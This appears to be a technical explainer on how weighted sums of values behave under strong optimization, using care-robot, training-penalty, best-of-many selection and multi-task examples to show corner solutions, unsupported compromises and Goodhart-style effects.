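# How weighted sums of values fail under strong optimization

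## Adding up values with weights: the basic terms

A weighted sum is a rule for choosing among options that serve several values to different degrees. A value, in this sense, is anything that an option can serve more or less well, such as safety, honesty or a patient's freedom to decide. To apply the rule, a designer scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by a weight that stands for the value's importance, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. For n values the total is

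U = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wn·vn

where v1 to vn are the option's scores and w1 to wn are the weights. No weight may be negative, since a negative weight would reward an option for serving a value badly. The technical literature calls the method linear scalarization, because a linear formula turns a list of numbers into a single number, a scalar.

People use weighted sums when they have several aims and need to make one decision. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) used them to choose norms for a society of people or software agents, and counted the moral values that each norm supports. Developers of language models combine several rewards in training, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) cites a case with separate rewards for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness.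 Public scoring systems also use weighted sums, such as when a transplant authority adds weighted points to rank patients waiting for an organ.

Some researchers also use weights to describe a person. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, represent what someone cares about as a list of weights, each between 0 and 1, that add up to 1. Fixing the sum at 1 doesn't limit how the options can be ranked, because only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. Multiplying every weight by ten, for example, makes every total ten times larger and leaves the options in the same order.

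According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to pursue several objectives, most scalarization methods in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use weighted sums because they are simple. They are simple partly because, when an agent collects rewards over many steps, weighting the rewards at each step and then adding up the steps gives the same total as adding up the steps first and then applying the weights. The designer can therefore merge all the values into one reward from the start and use a standard training algorithm. Non-linear formulas generally don't allow this. Vamplew and colleagues accept their added difficulty in many cases, because a linear formula may fail to capture the behaviour the designer intended.

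### A care robot with three options

A robot looks after a patient at home and has to give them medicine they do not always want. This example follows, in outline, the care robot in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018), but the numbers used here are illustrative. The two values at stake are compliance with treatment and the patient's autonomy, each scored from 0 to 1.

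| Option | What the robot does | Compliance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives every dose on schedule, whatever the patient wants | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | Offers each dose and accepts a refusal | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | Accepts a refusal only after repeated persuasion | 0.75 | 0.4 |

A nurse might well choose something like C, because it secures more of the treatment than B and, unlike A, leaves the patient some say.

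Before a weighted sum can rank these options, someone has to decide how much autonomy a given amount of compliance is worth. This exchange rate is the amount of one value the system accepts in return for one unit of another, and it is set by the ratio of the weights. With a weight of 0.6 on compliance and 0.4 on autonomy, one unit of compliance is worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units of autonomy. A robot with these weights would accept any loss of autonomy smaller than 0.15 for a gain of 0.1 in compliance, and would be indifferent at exactly 0.15.

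The rate is also the same whether the patient has almost complete autonomy or hardly any left, so the same gain elsewhere makup for losing the next 0.15. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory" because a large enough improvement on one criterion can make up for a deterioration on another. An engineer trading a little weight against a little cost may want that. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), a critique of common methods for training AI systems on human preferences, treats the same property as a defect, because a single weighted reward cannot preserve a priority that is supposed to hold however much other values improve.

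### The frontier and the sliding line

The option set is everything the system can choose from. Its members may be single actions, policies (rules that specify what to do in each situation) or regulations for a whole society. A, B and C form a very small option set.

Some options are not worth considering whatever the exchange rate. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, illustrate this with a buyer who wants a cheap, fast car and has four to choose from:

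| Car | Price (euros) | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| VW Beetle | 3,000 | 120 |
| BMW | 50,000 | 210 |
| Lincoln | 60,000 | 130 |
| Ferrari | 100,000 | 232 |

The BMW is both cheaper and faster than the Lincoln, so a buyer who cares only about price and speed has no reason to take the Lincoln. The BMW dominates it, meaning it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari are all Pareto-optimal, because among these three more speed always costs more. Whether an option is Pareto-optimal depends on which values the buyer counts. If the buyer also wants a long car, the Lincoln, at eight metres, becomes Pareto-optimal too.

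The frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal options, plotted with one axis for each value. In the robot's case, A, B and C are all on the frontier, because switching from any one of them to another improves one value and worsens the other.

A weighted sum with no zero weights never picks a dominated option. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper about where to place material in a structure, gives this as a theorem. If one option is at least as good as another on every value and better on one, then every term in its total is at least as large and one term is larger, so its total is higher. The guarantee weakens when a weight is zero. Suppose the robot had a fourth plan that scored (1.0, 0.3). With no weight on autonomy, that plan would tie with A, although it is better. The theorem does not establish whether every Pareto-optimal option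 can win under some set of weights.

A drawing shows how the weights make their choice. Put compliance on the horizontal axis and autonomy on the vertical one, so that each option is a point. All the points with the same total lie on a straight line, which has the equation

v2 = U/w2 − (w1/w2)·v1

Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope is the negative of the exchange rate. With weights of 0.6 on compliance and 0.4 on autonomy, the line falls by 1.5 units of autonomy for every unit of compliance. Higher totals lie on parallel lines farther from the origin.

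We can find the option with the highest total by laying a ruler along one of the low lines, near the corner where both scores are zero, and sliding it outward without turning it. The last option the ruler touches is that option. If it touches two last options at the same moment, they tie. Changing the weights changes the ruler's angle, which may change the last option it touches. With three values, the line becomes a plane. With more than three, nobody can draw the picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

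Emmerich and Deutz draw the same construction for option sets with a smooth frontier, where the line ends up tangent to the frontier. The two have the same slope at that point, so the available options there trade one value for another at the rate set by the weights.

### Bulges, dents and two confusing words

The ruler behaves differently on frontiers of different shapes, and the literature's terms for these shapes are confusing. From here on, more is better on every axis. A frontier bulges outward if the part between any two of its points lies beyond the straight line joining them. It is dented inward where it falls short of such a line.

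Many authors write "convex" and "concave" instead, and which word means trouble depends on the author. Frommann works with engineering criteria such as mass and drag, of which less is better. He tests several formulas on two invented frontiers that both run from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The one that he calls concave has the equation

c2 = 1 − 0.5·c1 − 0.5·c1²

At c1 = 0.5 this gives c2 = 0.625. Subtracting each number from 1, so that more is better, gives the point (0.5, 0.375). The straight line between the two ends passes through (0.5, 0.5), so the frontier lies below the line and curves inward. His convex frontier has a c2 of about 0.26 at the same c1, which becomes (0.5, 0.74), so it lies above the line and curves outward.

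*A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) uses the opposite wording. Its task is to maximize, and it says that weighted sums work well for "concave" problems but trace an incomplete frontier for "non-concave" ones. Both usages are correct, because changing the sign of a cost makes it a benefit and turns a convex function into a concave one. The terms also describe different things, since the macroeconomic paper applies them to the functions that its model maximizes and Frommann applies them to the frontier.

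Mathematicians also call a region convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Reversing the axes doesn't change whether a region is convex. When more is better, the region below a frontier that bulges outward is convex, even though the frontier itself, as the graph of a function, is concave. Critics of weighted rewards in AI training usually apply the word to the region. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, for example, uses "non-convex regions" of the frontier to mean dents in it.

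### Optimization strength

Optimization strength is how far something pushes the choice towards the highest total. It can grow through a wider search, as when a planning program compares ten thousand plans instead of ten, or through longer training, in which each round of reward shifts a learning system's behaviour a little more towards whatever raises the total. The option set can also grow, because the system has gained a new tool, permission or skill. In the drawing, a wider search and longer training bring the choice closer to the point where the ruler last touches the option set, while a larger option set can push the frontier outward.

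Adding options never lowers the best available total, because the old options remain available, but it can lower the chosen option's score on any single value. For example, a planner might give two values a weight of 0.5 each, and the best option it has found might score 0.6 on both, for a total of 0.6. A wider search then finds an option that scores 1.0 on the first value and 0.3 on the second, for a total of 0.65. Correctly applying the weights, the planner switches to the new option, and the score on the second value drops by half.

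This is why a poor set of weights can look harmless for a long time. A weak optimizer tends to stay near its starting point, which is often an arrangement that people already live with, and the weights determine only small adjustments. A strong optimizer can end up far from there, at a point that the weights alone determine.

### Four ways to go wrong

Strong optimization of a weighted sum can fail in four ways. It can give up one value entirely for small gains in another, producing a corner solution, which is a choice at an extreme point of the option set. It can miss a good compromise, because some Pareto-optimal options, such as C, lie in a dent in the frontier where no weights rank them first. Its result can depend on how each value is scaled, so the same weights can rank a different option first after a change of units. Finally, the people whose priorities the weights should express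 may not have stable weights to give.

These failures differ from the more familiar problem in reward design, where the designer leaves something out or measures the wrong thing. Vamplew and colleagues note that such errors are frequent and can lead a system far from what its designer wanted. Better measurement is a sensible response to them, but it does not remove the other four failures, which can occur even when the designer has included every value and measured each one correctly.

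## Theory: why a weighted sum can give up one value entirely

An option set has straight sides when every limit on the options is linear, such as when there is a fixed number of hours and each task takes a fixed time. When the ruler slides across such a set, the last thing it touches is a corner.

This picture holds generally in linear programming, which maximizes linear totals under linear limits. If a linear total has a maximum on a flat-sided set with corners, it reaches that maximum at an extreme point, meaning a point that does not lie between two other points of the set. This is because a linear total changes at a constant rate along any straight line. From a point inside the set, it is always possible to move in the direction in which the total rises, so no inside point can be the best. Along an edge, the total either rises steadily towards one end or stays level, so one of the ends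 is at least as good as any point in between.

"Extreme" describes the shape of the set here, and an extreme point need not put any value at its minimum. Emmerich and Deutz solve a small problem whose two variables can stand for the care robot's compliance and autonomy scores. Neither score may fall below zero, and there are two further limits:

autonomy ≤ 4 − 2·compliance

autonomy ≤ 2 − 0.5·compliance

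The corners, written as (compliance, autonomy), are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.33, 1.33). At equal weights the best corner is (1.33, 1.33), which serves both values, and it stays the best as long as neither weight is more than twice the other. Weights of 0.67 on compliance and 0.33 on autonomy put the ratio just above 2, so the best corner becomes (2, 0). Moving there raises the weighted sum by half a percent, from 1.333 to 1.340, and reduces autonomy from 1.33 to zero.

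How many values can stay above zero depends on how many limits they share. In a problem with n variables, n limits hold exactly at a typical corner. If ten values share one budget and none can go below zero, the budget can be only one of the ten limits that hold, so at least nine values are zero and the best option serves just one. Two shared limits, as in Emmerich and Deutz's problem, allow two values above zero. A real system usually works under many limits, so some of its corners may be fairly balanced.

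### One budget and nearly equal weights

Suppose the robot has 10 hours to divide between compliance and autonomy, and each hour raises the corresponding score by one point. The weights are 0.51 for compliance and 0.49 for autonomy, so the designer regards the two as almost equally important. Spending all 10 hours on compliance gives a weighted total of 5.1, while an even split gives 5.0. A robot that maximizes the total therefore spends no time on autonomy, even though this raises the total by only 2 percent over an even split.

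Each hour moved from autonomy to compliance adds 0.51 and subtracts 0.49, a net gain of 0.02. The gain is the same for the first hour as for the last, so a search that accepts every improvement ends with all 10 hours on compliance. If the weights were swapped, it would end with all 10 on autonomy.

When the values share a fixed amount of effort and returns are constant, the weighted sum is highest if all the effort goes to the value with the highest product of weight and score per unit of effort. If an hour added 1.1 points of autonomy and only 1 point of compliance, the products would be 0.539 and 0.51, and autonomy would get all 10 hours despite its lower weight (0.49 against 0.51).

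The arithmetic is correct. The corner is the best option for someone who would trade autonomy for compliance at this rate at every level, even when it means giving up the patient's last bit of autonomy. But it is doubtful that anyone would. A person who calls the two values about equally important is probably thinking of options with a fair amount of both, and the weighted sum extends that judgment to options with no autonomy at all.

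### When the best option is a compromise

Suppose instead that returns diminish, so h hours on a value produce a score of √h. Four hours give 2 points, and the third point takes five more hours. With the same weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best split is about 5.2 hours for compliance and 4.8 for autonomy. Spending all ten hours on compliance would cut the weighted total from 2.24 to 1.61.

The difference lies in the marginal return, which is the extra score from a little more effort. Write vi(ei) for the score that effort ei produces on value i, and vi′(ei) for its marginal return. Moving a small amount of effort ε from value j to value i changes the total by about

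ε·[wi·vi′(ei) − wj·vj′(ej)]

If the bracket is positive, the move raises the total. If it is negative, the opposite move does. At the best split neither can help, so any two values that receive effort must satisfy

wi·vi′(ei) = wj·vj′(ej)

At the optimum, all values that receive effort have the same weighted marginal return. A value receives nothing only if its weighted marginal return at zero effort is no higher than this common level. For the square root, the marginal return is 1/(2√e), so setting the weighted returns equal gives a ratio of efforts of (0.51/0.49)², or about 1.08, which is the split of 5.2 to 4.8.

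*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a version of this condition that covers more general limits. It defines an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost. If utility is concave (no increasing returns) and the cost function is convex (no falling marginal costs), a state that uses up the resources and makes all sensitivities equal is the best one available.

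Their example is a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the plain sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores may add up to at most 100. Although the sum is linear, the best state has a score of 5 on each attribute, because each further point on an attribute uses up more of the limit than the one before. A linear sum can thus produce a compromise when the frontier of the option set bulges outward.

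Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorems concern a different case, in which the designer leaves an attribute out of the objective. The optimizer drives that attribute down because it can trade all of it for attributes the objective includes. In the example with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, autonomy ends at zero even though the designer has left nothing out.

With constant returns, the two sides of the marginal condition are 0.51 and 0.49 at every split, so no split makes them equal. Diminishing returns can still leave one value with no time at all. Suppose h hours produce a score of ln(1 + h), and the weights are 0.95 for compliance and 0.05 for autonomy. After 10 hours on compliance, its weighted marginal return is still 0.95/11, or 0.086, while autonomy would start at only 0.05. Autonomy gets nothing until the budget exceeds 18 hours. The square root avoids this because its slope at zero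 is infinite, which guarantees every value some time. That time can be short. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, autonomy gets about seven minutes out of the 10 hours.

Where returns increase, the marginal condition can even hold at the worst split. Emmerich and Deutz consider a rectangle that should have a large area and a short perimeter, as when a farmer wants a big field and little fencing. With weights of 0.5 each, a square of side s has a total of 0.5·s² − 2·s. The condition holds at s = 2, where the total is −2. Having no field gives 0, and a square of side 10 gives 30. Beyond that, the total grows without limit, so maximizing it always favors a larger field, however much fencing that takes. The frontier in this problem is dented inward.

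### Training with a penalty for change

A gain of 2 percent may be too small for a weak optimizer to find or act on. We can calculate exactly how strongly a system acts on it for one common kind of training, in which the developer rewards a model for a high total and penalizes it for leaving its starting behaviour. The developer maximizes the average total U minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. A large η means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimization.

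Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that the best solution multiplies the old probability of each option by exp(η·U), where U is the option's total, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two options, so their odds change by a factor of exp(η·d), where d is the difference between their totals.

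In the 10-hour example, putting all the hours into compliance beats the even split by 0.1. The table shows how the effect of this difference depends on η, assuming all divisions of the hours are equally likely at the start.

| η | Odds of all compliance against an even split | Average hours left for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.5 |

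The weights are the same in every row. At η = 1, a tester would hardly notice the loss of autonomy, but at η = 100 almost no autonomy is left.

Longer training can have the same effect as a weaker penalty. In Lu and Jiang's analysis, each step carries a penalty for leaving the behaviour that the previous step produced, and the logarithm of the odds grows by η·d every time. Ten steps at η = 10 therefore do as much as one step at η = 100. If the penalty is instead always for moving away from the original model, as in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the best solution depends on the strength of the penalty, and further steps only bring the model closer to that solution. In both cases, the formula describes an ideal step that real training approximates. Under the formula, an option with a probability of zero stays at zero, so a model won't move to a corner that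 it never tries.

Lu and Jiang's formula also predicts which values will decline. After a small training step, the average score on a value rises if that score is positively correlated with the total among the options the model currently produces, and falls if the correlation is negative. Suppose autonomy and compliance share a fixed budget of hours, with constant and equal returns. Each hour spent on autonomy is taken from compliance, so if autonomy has the smaller weight, options that score higher on it have lower totals, and its average score falls. The correlation can change sign as the model's behaviour shifts, so a value may improve early in training and decline later. Lu and Jiang saw this happen to one reward in several language models.

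### Growing resources

A system can also become stronger by having more resources. Suppose the robot's total is ln x + y, where x is the number of hours spent on autonomy, which has diminishing returns, and y is the number spent on compliance, which has constant returns. If there are R hours altogether and R is above 1, the total is highest when the marginal returns are equal, 1/x = 1, so x = 1 and y = R − 1. Autonomy gets one hour whether there are 10 hours or 1,000 hours shared among many robots.

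A higher weight on autonomy raises this level, but the level still doesn't grow as the robot gets more hours. With a weight of 5 on ln x, autonomy gets 5 hours whether the robot has 10 hours or 1,000. A designer who tested the system with 10 hours could easily conclude that the weight had secured half of the robot's time for autonomy, when it had secured a fixed 5 hours.

Autonomy can also shrink in absolute terms if the robot gets better at producing compliance. If each hour of compliance work yields k points instead of one, the condition becomes 1/x = k, so a tenfold improvement cuts the time for autonomy from one hour to six minutes. Because the logarithm falls without limit as x approaches zero, it keeps x from reaching exactly zero, but x can still get arbitrarily close.

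One value's share can shrink toward zero even when both values have diminishing returns. If the compliance score is √y and the autonomy score is ln x, the best split has x = 2√y. Autonomy's hours then rise from about 18 out of 100 to about 2,000 out of a million, but its share falls from 18 percent to 0.2 percent. If both scores are logarithms, the shares stay constant. The split at large R depends on how quickly each marginal return falls compared with the other, and a test at small R may not reveal that.

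### Picking the highest total from many samples

A third kind of strong optimization is to generate many options and keep the one with the highest total. The result then depends on the tail of each value's distribution, where the rare high scores are. In a light tail, such as that of the normal distribution, higher scores quickly become rarer. Thomas and Kwa point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that fewer than 1 percent of normal samples at least four standard deviations above the average are also at least five above it. A heavy tail, such as that of financial returns, is one where the chance of a higher score falls more slowly than any exponential function.

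A high total is more likely to come from a mixture of both values if their distributions have light tails, and from one value alone if the tails are heavy. Suppose the two values are independent and the probability density of a high score x on either of them is proportional to exp(−x^c). The most likely way to reach a given total is then the one with the smallest sum of x^c over the two scores. For c = 2 and a total of 10, that sum is 25 + 25 = 50 if both values contribute 5 and 100 if one contributes everything, so the even mixture is far more likely. For c = 0.5, the sums are about 4.5 and 3.2, so the one-sided option is more likely. Thomas and Kwa locate the switch at c = 1. The contrast is the same as between diminishing and increasing returns, with improbability in place of effort.

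Thomas and Kwa, and later Kwa and colleagues, study Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In both papers, the measured score U is the sum of the true value V and an error X, and they ask what happens to V when someone selects for high U. They assume that V and X are independent. If X has a heavy tail and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, stricter and stricter selection brings the average of V back to where it would have been with no selection. If the tail of X is lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

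These theorems concern a value V plus an error X, but they also apply to two independent values. The proofs use only the tails of V and X and their independence, and Thomas and Kwa swap the two to cover the case where V has the heavier tail. So X can be a second value that the designer wanted, multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a system drafts investment plans and scores them on profit and on fairness to customers. Profit scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding any x above 1. Fairness scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The designer worries that profit will dominate the sum and gives it a weight of only 0.1, against 0.9 for fairness. For each batch, the table lists the profit and fairness scores that about one plan should exceed.

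| Plans drafted | Profit | Fairness | Profit × 0.1 | Fairness × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.7 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.3 |

With 100 plans to choose from, fairness influences the highest totals more than profit does, as the designer intended. With a million, the winner is nearly always the plan with the highest profit, and its fairness is close to a random draw. If profit has a smaller weight, it takes more plans for this to happen, but it still happens, because the weight shrinks profit scores by a fixed factor while the gap between the highest profit and fairness scores keeps growing as plans are added.

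This loss is milder than a corner solution because fairness returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's essay objected to the word "catastrophic" for that reason. The loss would be worse if very profitable plans used up something that fairness needs, but then the two values would no longer be independent. Thomas and Kwa call independence a strong assumption and say that real cases violate it. Without independence, the result can be worse even when all tails are light. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which X varies widely when V is within one standard deviation of its average, and X is zero otherwise. High totals then come mostly from options with V in that range, and no amount of selection raises V above it.

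The little available evidence suggests that the scores in current AI training may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the distribution of scores looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 random strings of text were harder to classify. A directed search for unusually high scores found only modest ones. These results are reassuring about two fairly small models with a single reward each, but they provide little evidence about systems scored on money, audience size or other quantities that have heavy tails in the world.

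### Diminishing returns as a remedy

The main reply to these arguments is that the designer should correct the scores and keep the sum. If the patient's first unit of autonomy matters more than the tenth, the autonomy score should rise steeply near zero and flatten out later. Maximizing a weighted sum of such scores can produce a compromise without any extra rule, as in the square-root example.

Engineers have worked this way for decades. Emmerich and Deutz describe a car buyer who rates satisfaction with speed from 0 to 10 and gains hardly anything above 180 km/h, since there are few occasions to drive that fast. They also describe desirability functions, which Harrington introduced for industrial quality control. In one common form, the score is 0 up to a lowest acceptable level a, 1 from a target level t upward, and in between

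((y − a)/(t − a))^l

where y is the measured performance. An exponent l of 0.5 gives a square-root curve with diminishing returns. With l = 1 the curve is a straight line, and with l = 1.5 returns increase up to the target. The same template can therefore produce a compromise or a corner, depending on a number that somebody has to choose.

The reply is mathematically sound, but in practice it requires a curve that is right far outside the range where anyone has judged it, because a strong optimizer can end up there. Suppose people have compared options with up to 10 hours for each value, and their judgments fit a score of √h perfectly. One designer extends the square root beyond 10 hours for both values. Another does so only for autonomy, and extends the compliance curve as a straight line with the slope it has at 10 hours. Both give the two values equal weight. The two designs fit the existing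 judgments equally well, and with 20 hours to divide, both designs give each value 10. With 1,000 hours, the first gives autonomy 500 hours and the second gives it 10.

Flattening the curves completely at some level avoids this, but it can also hide differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe, and that programmers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1. But they also consider an agent that trades stocks, which should care about huge gains and losses and would have no incentive to take them into account if its reward were clipped. Flattening the curve at a higher level would preserve more of these differences but leave more room for one value to crowd out the others.

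Taking a logarithm is less drastic, but it only partly helps with heavy tails. In the investment example, the logarithm of profit has an exponential tail, which puts it exactly on Thomas and Kwa's border at c = 1. With equal weights, stricter selection then raises the average fairness of the selected plans to 2 standard deviations above the ordinary average. After that, fairness stays level while profit keeps growing.

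If people can judge trade-offs only near the options they know, the designer can ask them again as the system moves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this approach for objectives that omit some attributes. At regular intervals, a person gives the robot a new objective containing the attributes with the highest current sensitivities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round improves the outcome as long as some attributes are more sensitive than others, the robot wastes no resources, and it stays within the region where the person's current ranking of sensitivities holds. The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to revise its objective, and it must not interfere with their ability to revise it.

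## Theory: compromises that no choice of weights selects

A designer who dislikes the option a weighted sum selects will usually try other weights. For the care robot, changing the weights can switch the selected plan from A to B or back, but never to C, the plan in which the robot accepts a refusal only after repeated persuasion.

To prove this, let w be the weight on compliance and 1 − w the weight on autonomy. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so this covers every possible pair. The totals are

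A: w·1 + (1 − w)·0 = w

B: w·0.5 + (1 − w)·1 = 1 − 0.5w

C: w·0.75 + (1 − w)·0.4 = 0.4 + 0.35w

A beats C when w > 0.4 + 0.35w, or w above about 0.615. B beats C when 1 − 0.5w > 0.4 + 0.35w, or w below about 0.706. Every w from 0 to 1 meets at least one of these conditions, so A or B always beats C.

| Weight on compliance | Total of A | Total of B | Total of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
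| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

As the designer raises w, the robot keeps choosing B until w reaches two thirds, and then it switches to A, so the patient's autonomy drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. If the designer finds B too lax and A too harsh, no value of w will make the robot choose something in between.

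Researchers use the term "unsupported" for Pareto-optimal options that, like C, never come first under any weights. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues made the same argument about a care robot in 2018. Their robot has five actions, three of which no weighted sum can select.

A nurse who prefers C is being consistent. Moving from B to C gains 0.25 of compliance and loses 0.6 of autonomy, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of compliance is worth at least 2.4 units of autonomy. Moving from C to A gains another 0.25 of compliance and loses the remaining 0.4 of autonomy. The nurse rejects that move, so here a unit of compliance must be worth no more than 1.6 units of autonomy. The two judgments are compatible if autonomy becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. But a weighted sum uses the same exchange rate for both moves, and that rate can't be both at least 2.4 and at most 1.6.

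Whether any weights select C also depends on the robot's other options. Suppose that at first the robot cannot give a dose against the patient's will, leaving only B and C. With w at 0.8, C wins by 0.68 to 0.60, as the designer wanted. An upgrade then makes A possible. Its total is 0.80, so the robot switches to A and the patient loses all autonomy. The designer can't get C back by adjusting the weights, because no weights select C when A is available.

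### Supporting lines

In the drawing with one axis for each value, an option can come first only if some straight line, called a supporting line, passes through it with no other option beyond the line. Where the frontier bulges outward, every point has a supporting line. In a dent, every line through a point has some option beyond it, so whatever the weights, some other option has a higher weighted sum.

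Engineers have known about this geometry for decades. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why weighted sums reach all parts of the frontier only when it bulges outward.

There is also a short proof that works for any number of values. An equal mixture of A and B has scores halfway between theirs, (0.75, 0.5), so it matches C on compliance and beats it on autonomy. Under any weights, the mixture's total is the average of A's and B's totals, so at least one of them has a total as high as the mixture's, which is at least as high as C's. The same reasoning rules out any option that some mixture of other options matches or beats on every value.

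The converse also holds. If no mixture beats an option on every value, then some set of weights puts that option first, possibly tied with others. The set of all mixtures and the set of all points better than the option on every value are both convex and don't overlap, so a flat surface separates them. The slope of that surface gives the weights. When the frontier bulges outward everywhere, no mixture beats any of its points on every value, so such weights exist for every Pareto-optimal option.

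A weighted sum can miss infinitely many compromises on a smooth frontier. Suppose the frontier is v2 = (1 − v1)², which curves inward along its whole length from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With equal weights of 0.5, a line of constant total is tangent to the frontier at (0.5, 0.25), but the total is lowest there, at 0.375, compared with 0.5 at both ends.

Changing the units of a score doesn't remove a dent. If the designer doubles every autonomy score, the line from A to B stretches along with C, and C stays below it. But a curved change can remove the dent. If the designer takes the square root of each autonomy score, because the first bit of autonomy matters most, C's score rises from 0.4 to 0.63 while A and B keep their 0 and 1. C then comes first whenever w is between roughly 0.60 and 0.72. Scoring a value with diminishing returns can therefore let some unsupported options come first, provided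 that the designer chooses the right curve.

Other formulas can select compromises in a dent in the Pareto frontier without changing the scores. A weighted sum has no curvature, and according to *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005), research on optimization has related a formula's curvature to the Pareto-optimal points it can capture.

### Even steps in the weights, uneven steps in the options

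Even when every compromise can be selected by some choice of weights, those weights may be hard to find. If C had an autonomy score of 0.51 instead of 0.4, it would lie just above the line from A to B, and the weighted sum would select it, but only for w between 0.662 and 0.671. A designer who tried 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 would see only A and B and might conclude that no compromise between them existed.

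The same thing happens on smooth frontiers that are nearly straight. Suppose again that the robot divides 10 hours between compliance and autonomy. If h hours produce a score of √h, the returns diminish quickly and the frontier has a clear bulge. If they produce a score of h^0.9, the returns diminish only slightly. Setting the weighted marginal returns equal, as in the earlier examples, gives these divisions of the time:

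| Weight on compliance | Hours for compliance with √h | Hours for compliance with h^0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

In the right-hand column, the first step in the weight covers almost the entire range, and the other three steps change very little. To get 7.5 hours for compliance, the designer would need a weight of about 0.527.

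This is a nuisance for anyone who uses weighted sums to map the available compromises before choosing one. Botros, Wilde and colleagues, who work on robotics, write that uniformly spaced weights are often inefficient and come with no bounds on the error. Das and Dennis developed a method and proved that its evenly spaced settings produce evenly spaced points on the frontier. A finer grid of weights also helps when the frontier bulges outward, but it can't find an option in a dent.

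### Several tasks in one model

The dents so far have come from invented numbers, but Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, derived them from the structure of a machine learning model. In multi-task learning, a developer trains one model to make several kinds of prediction from the same input, usually by minimizing a weighted sum of the errors. Hu, Xian and colleagues examined whether every Pareto-optimal model is the best one under some set of weights.

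In their simple linear model, a shared layer compresses the input into q numbers, and each of k tasks multiplies these by its own coefficients and adds them up to make its prediction. If q is at least k, the shared layer can carry a separate number for each task. Every task then reaches the lowest error a linear model allows, so the frontier shrinks to a single point, and any choice of weights leads to it. Hu and colleagues note that the same is true of non-linear networks if they are wide enough.

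If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for room. Take the extreme case of q = 1, where all tasks have to share one number. Choosing that number amounts to choosing a direction s of length 1, and task i gets the score

(ŷi · s)²

where ŷi is the best linear prediction for that task. The score is a square because a task can multiply the shared number by a negative coefficient, so pointing in the opposite direction is as useful as pointing in the right one. Each combination of positive and negative alignments produces its own curved surface of possible scores. There are 2^k combinations, but reversing all the signs at once changes nothing, which leaves 2^(k−1) surfaces. Three tasks give four surfaces and ten tasks give 512.

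Two surfaces that each curve outward can meet in a valley, as two hills do, and a point at the bottom of the valley can still be Pareto-optimal. The weighted sum rises away from the valley in a different direction on each surface, which Hu and colleagues call gradient disagreement. In their three-task example, the point that serves all three tasks equally well lies in such a valley, and no weights select it.

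For example, suppose there are three tasks, and the best predictions for any two of them have a correlation of −0.25. Score each task by the share of its predictable variation that the model captures. For each task, there is a lopsided model that scores 0 on it and 0.625 on the other two. A balanced model scores 0.357 on all three, and no other model does better on one task without doing worse on another. But the average of the three lopsided models is 0.417 on every task. By the same argument as with the mixture of A and B, for any choice of weights, at least one of the lopsided models has a higher weighted total than the balanced one.

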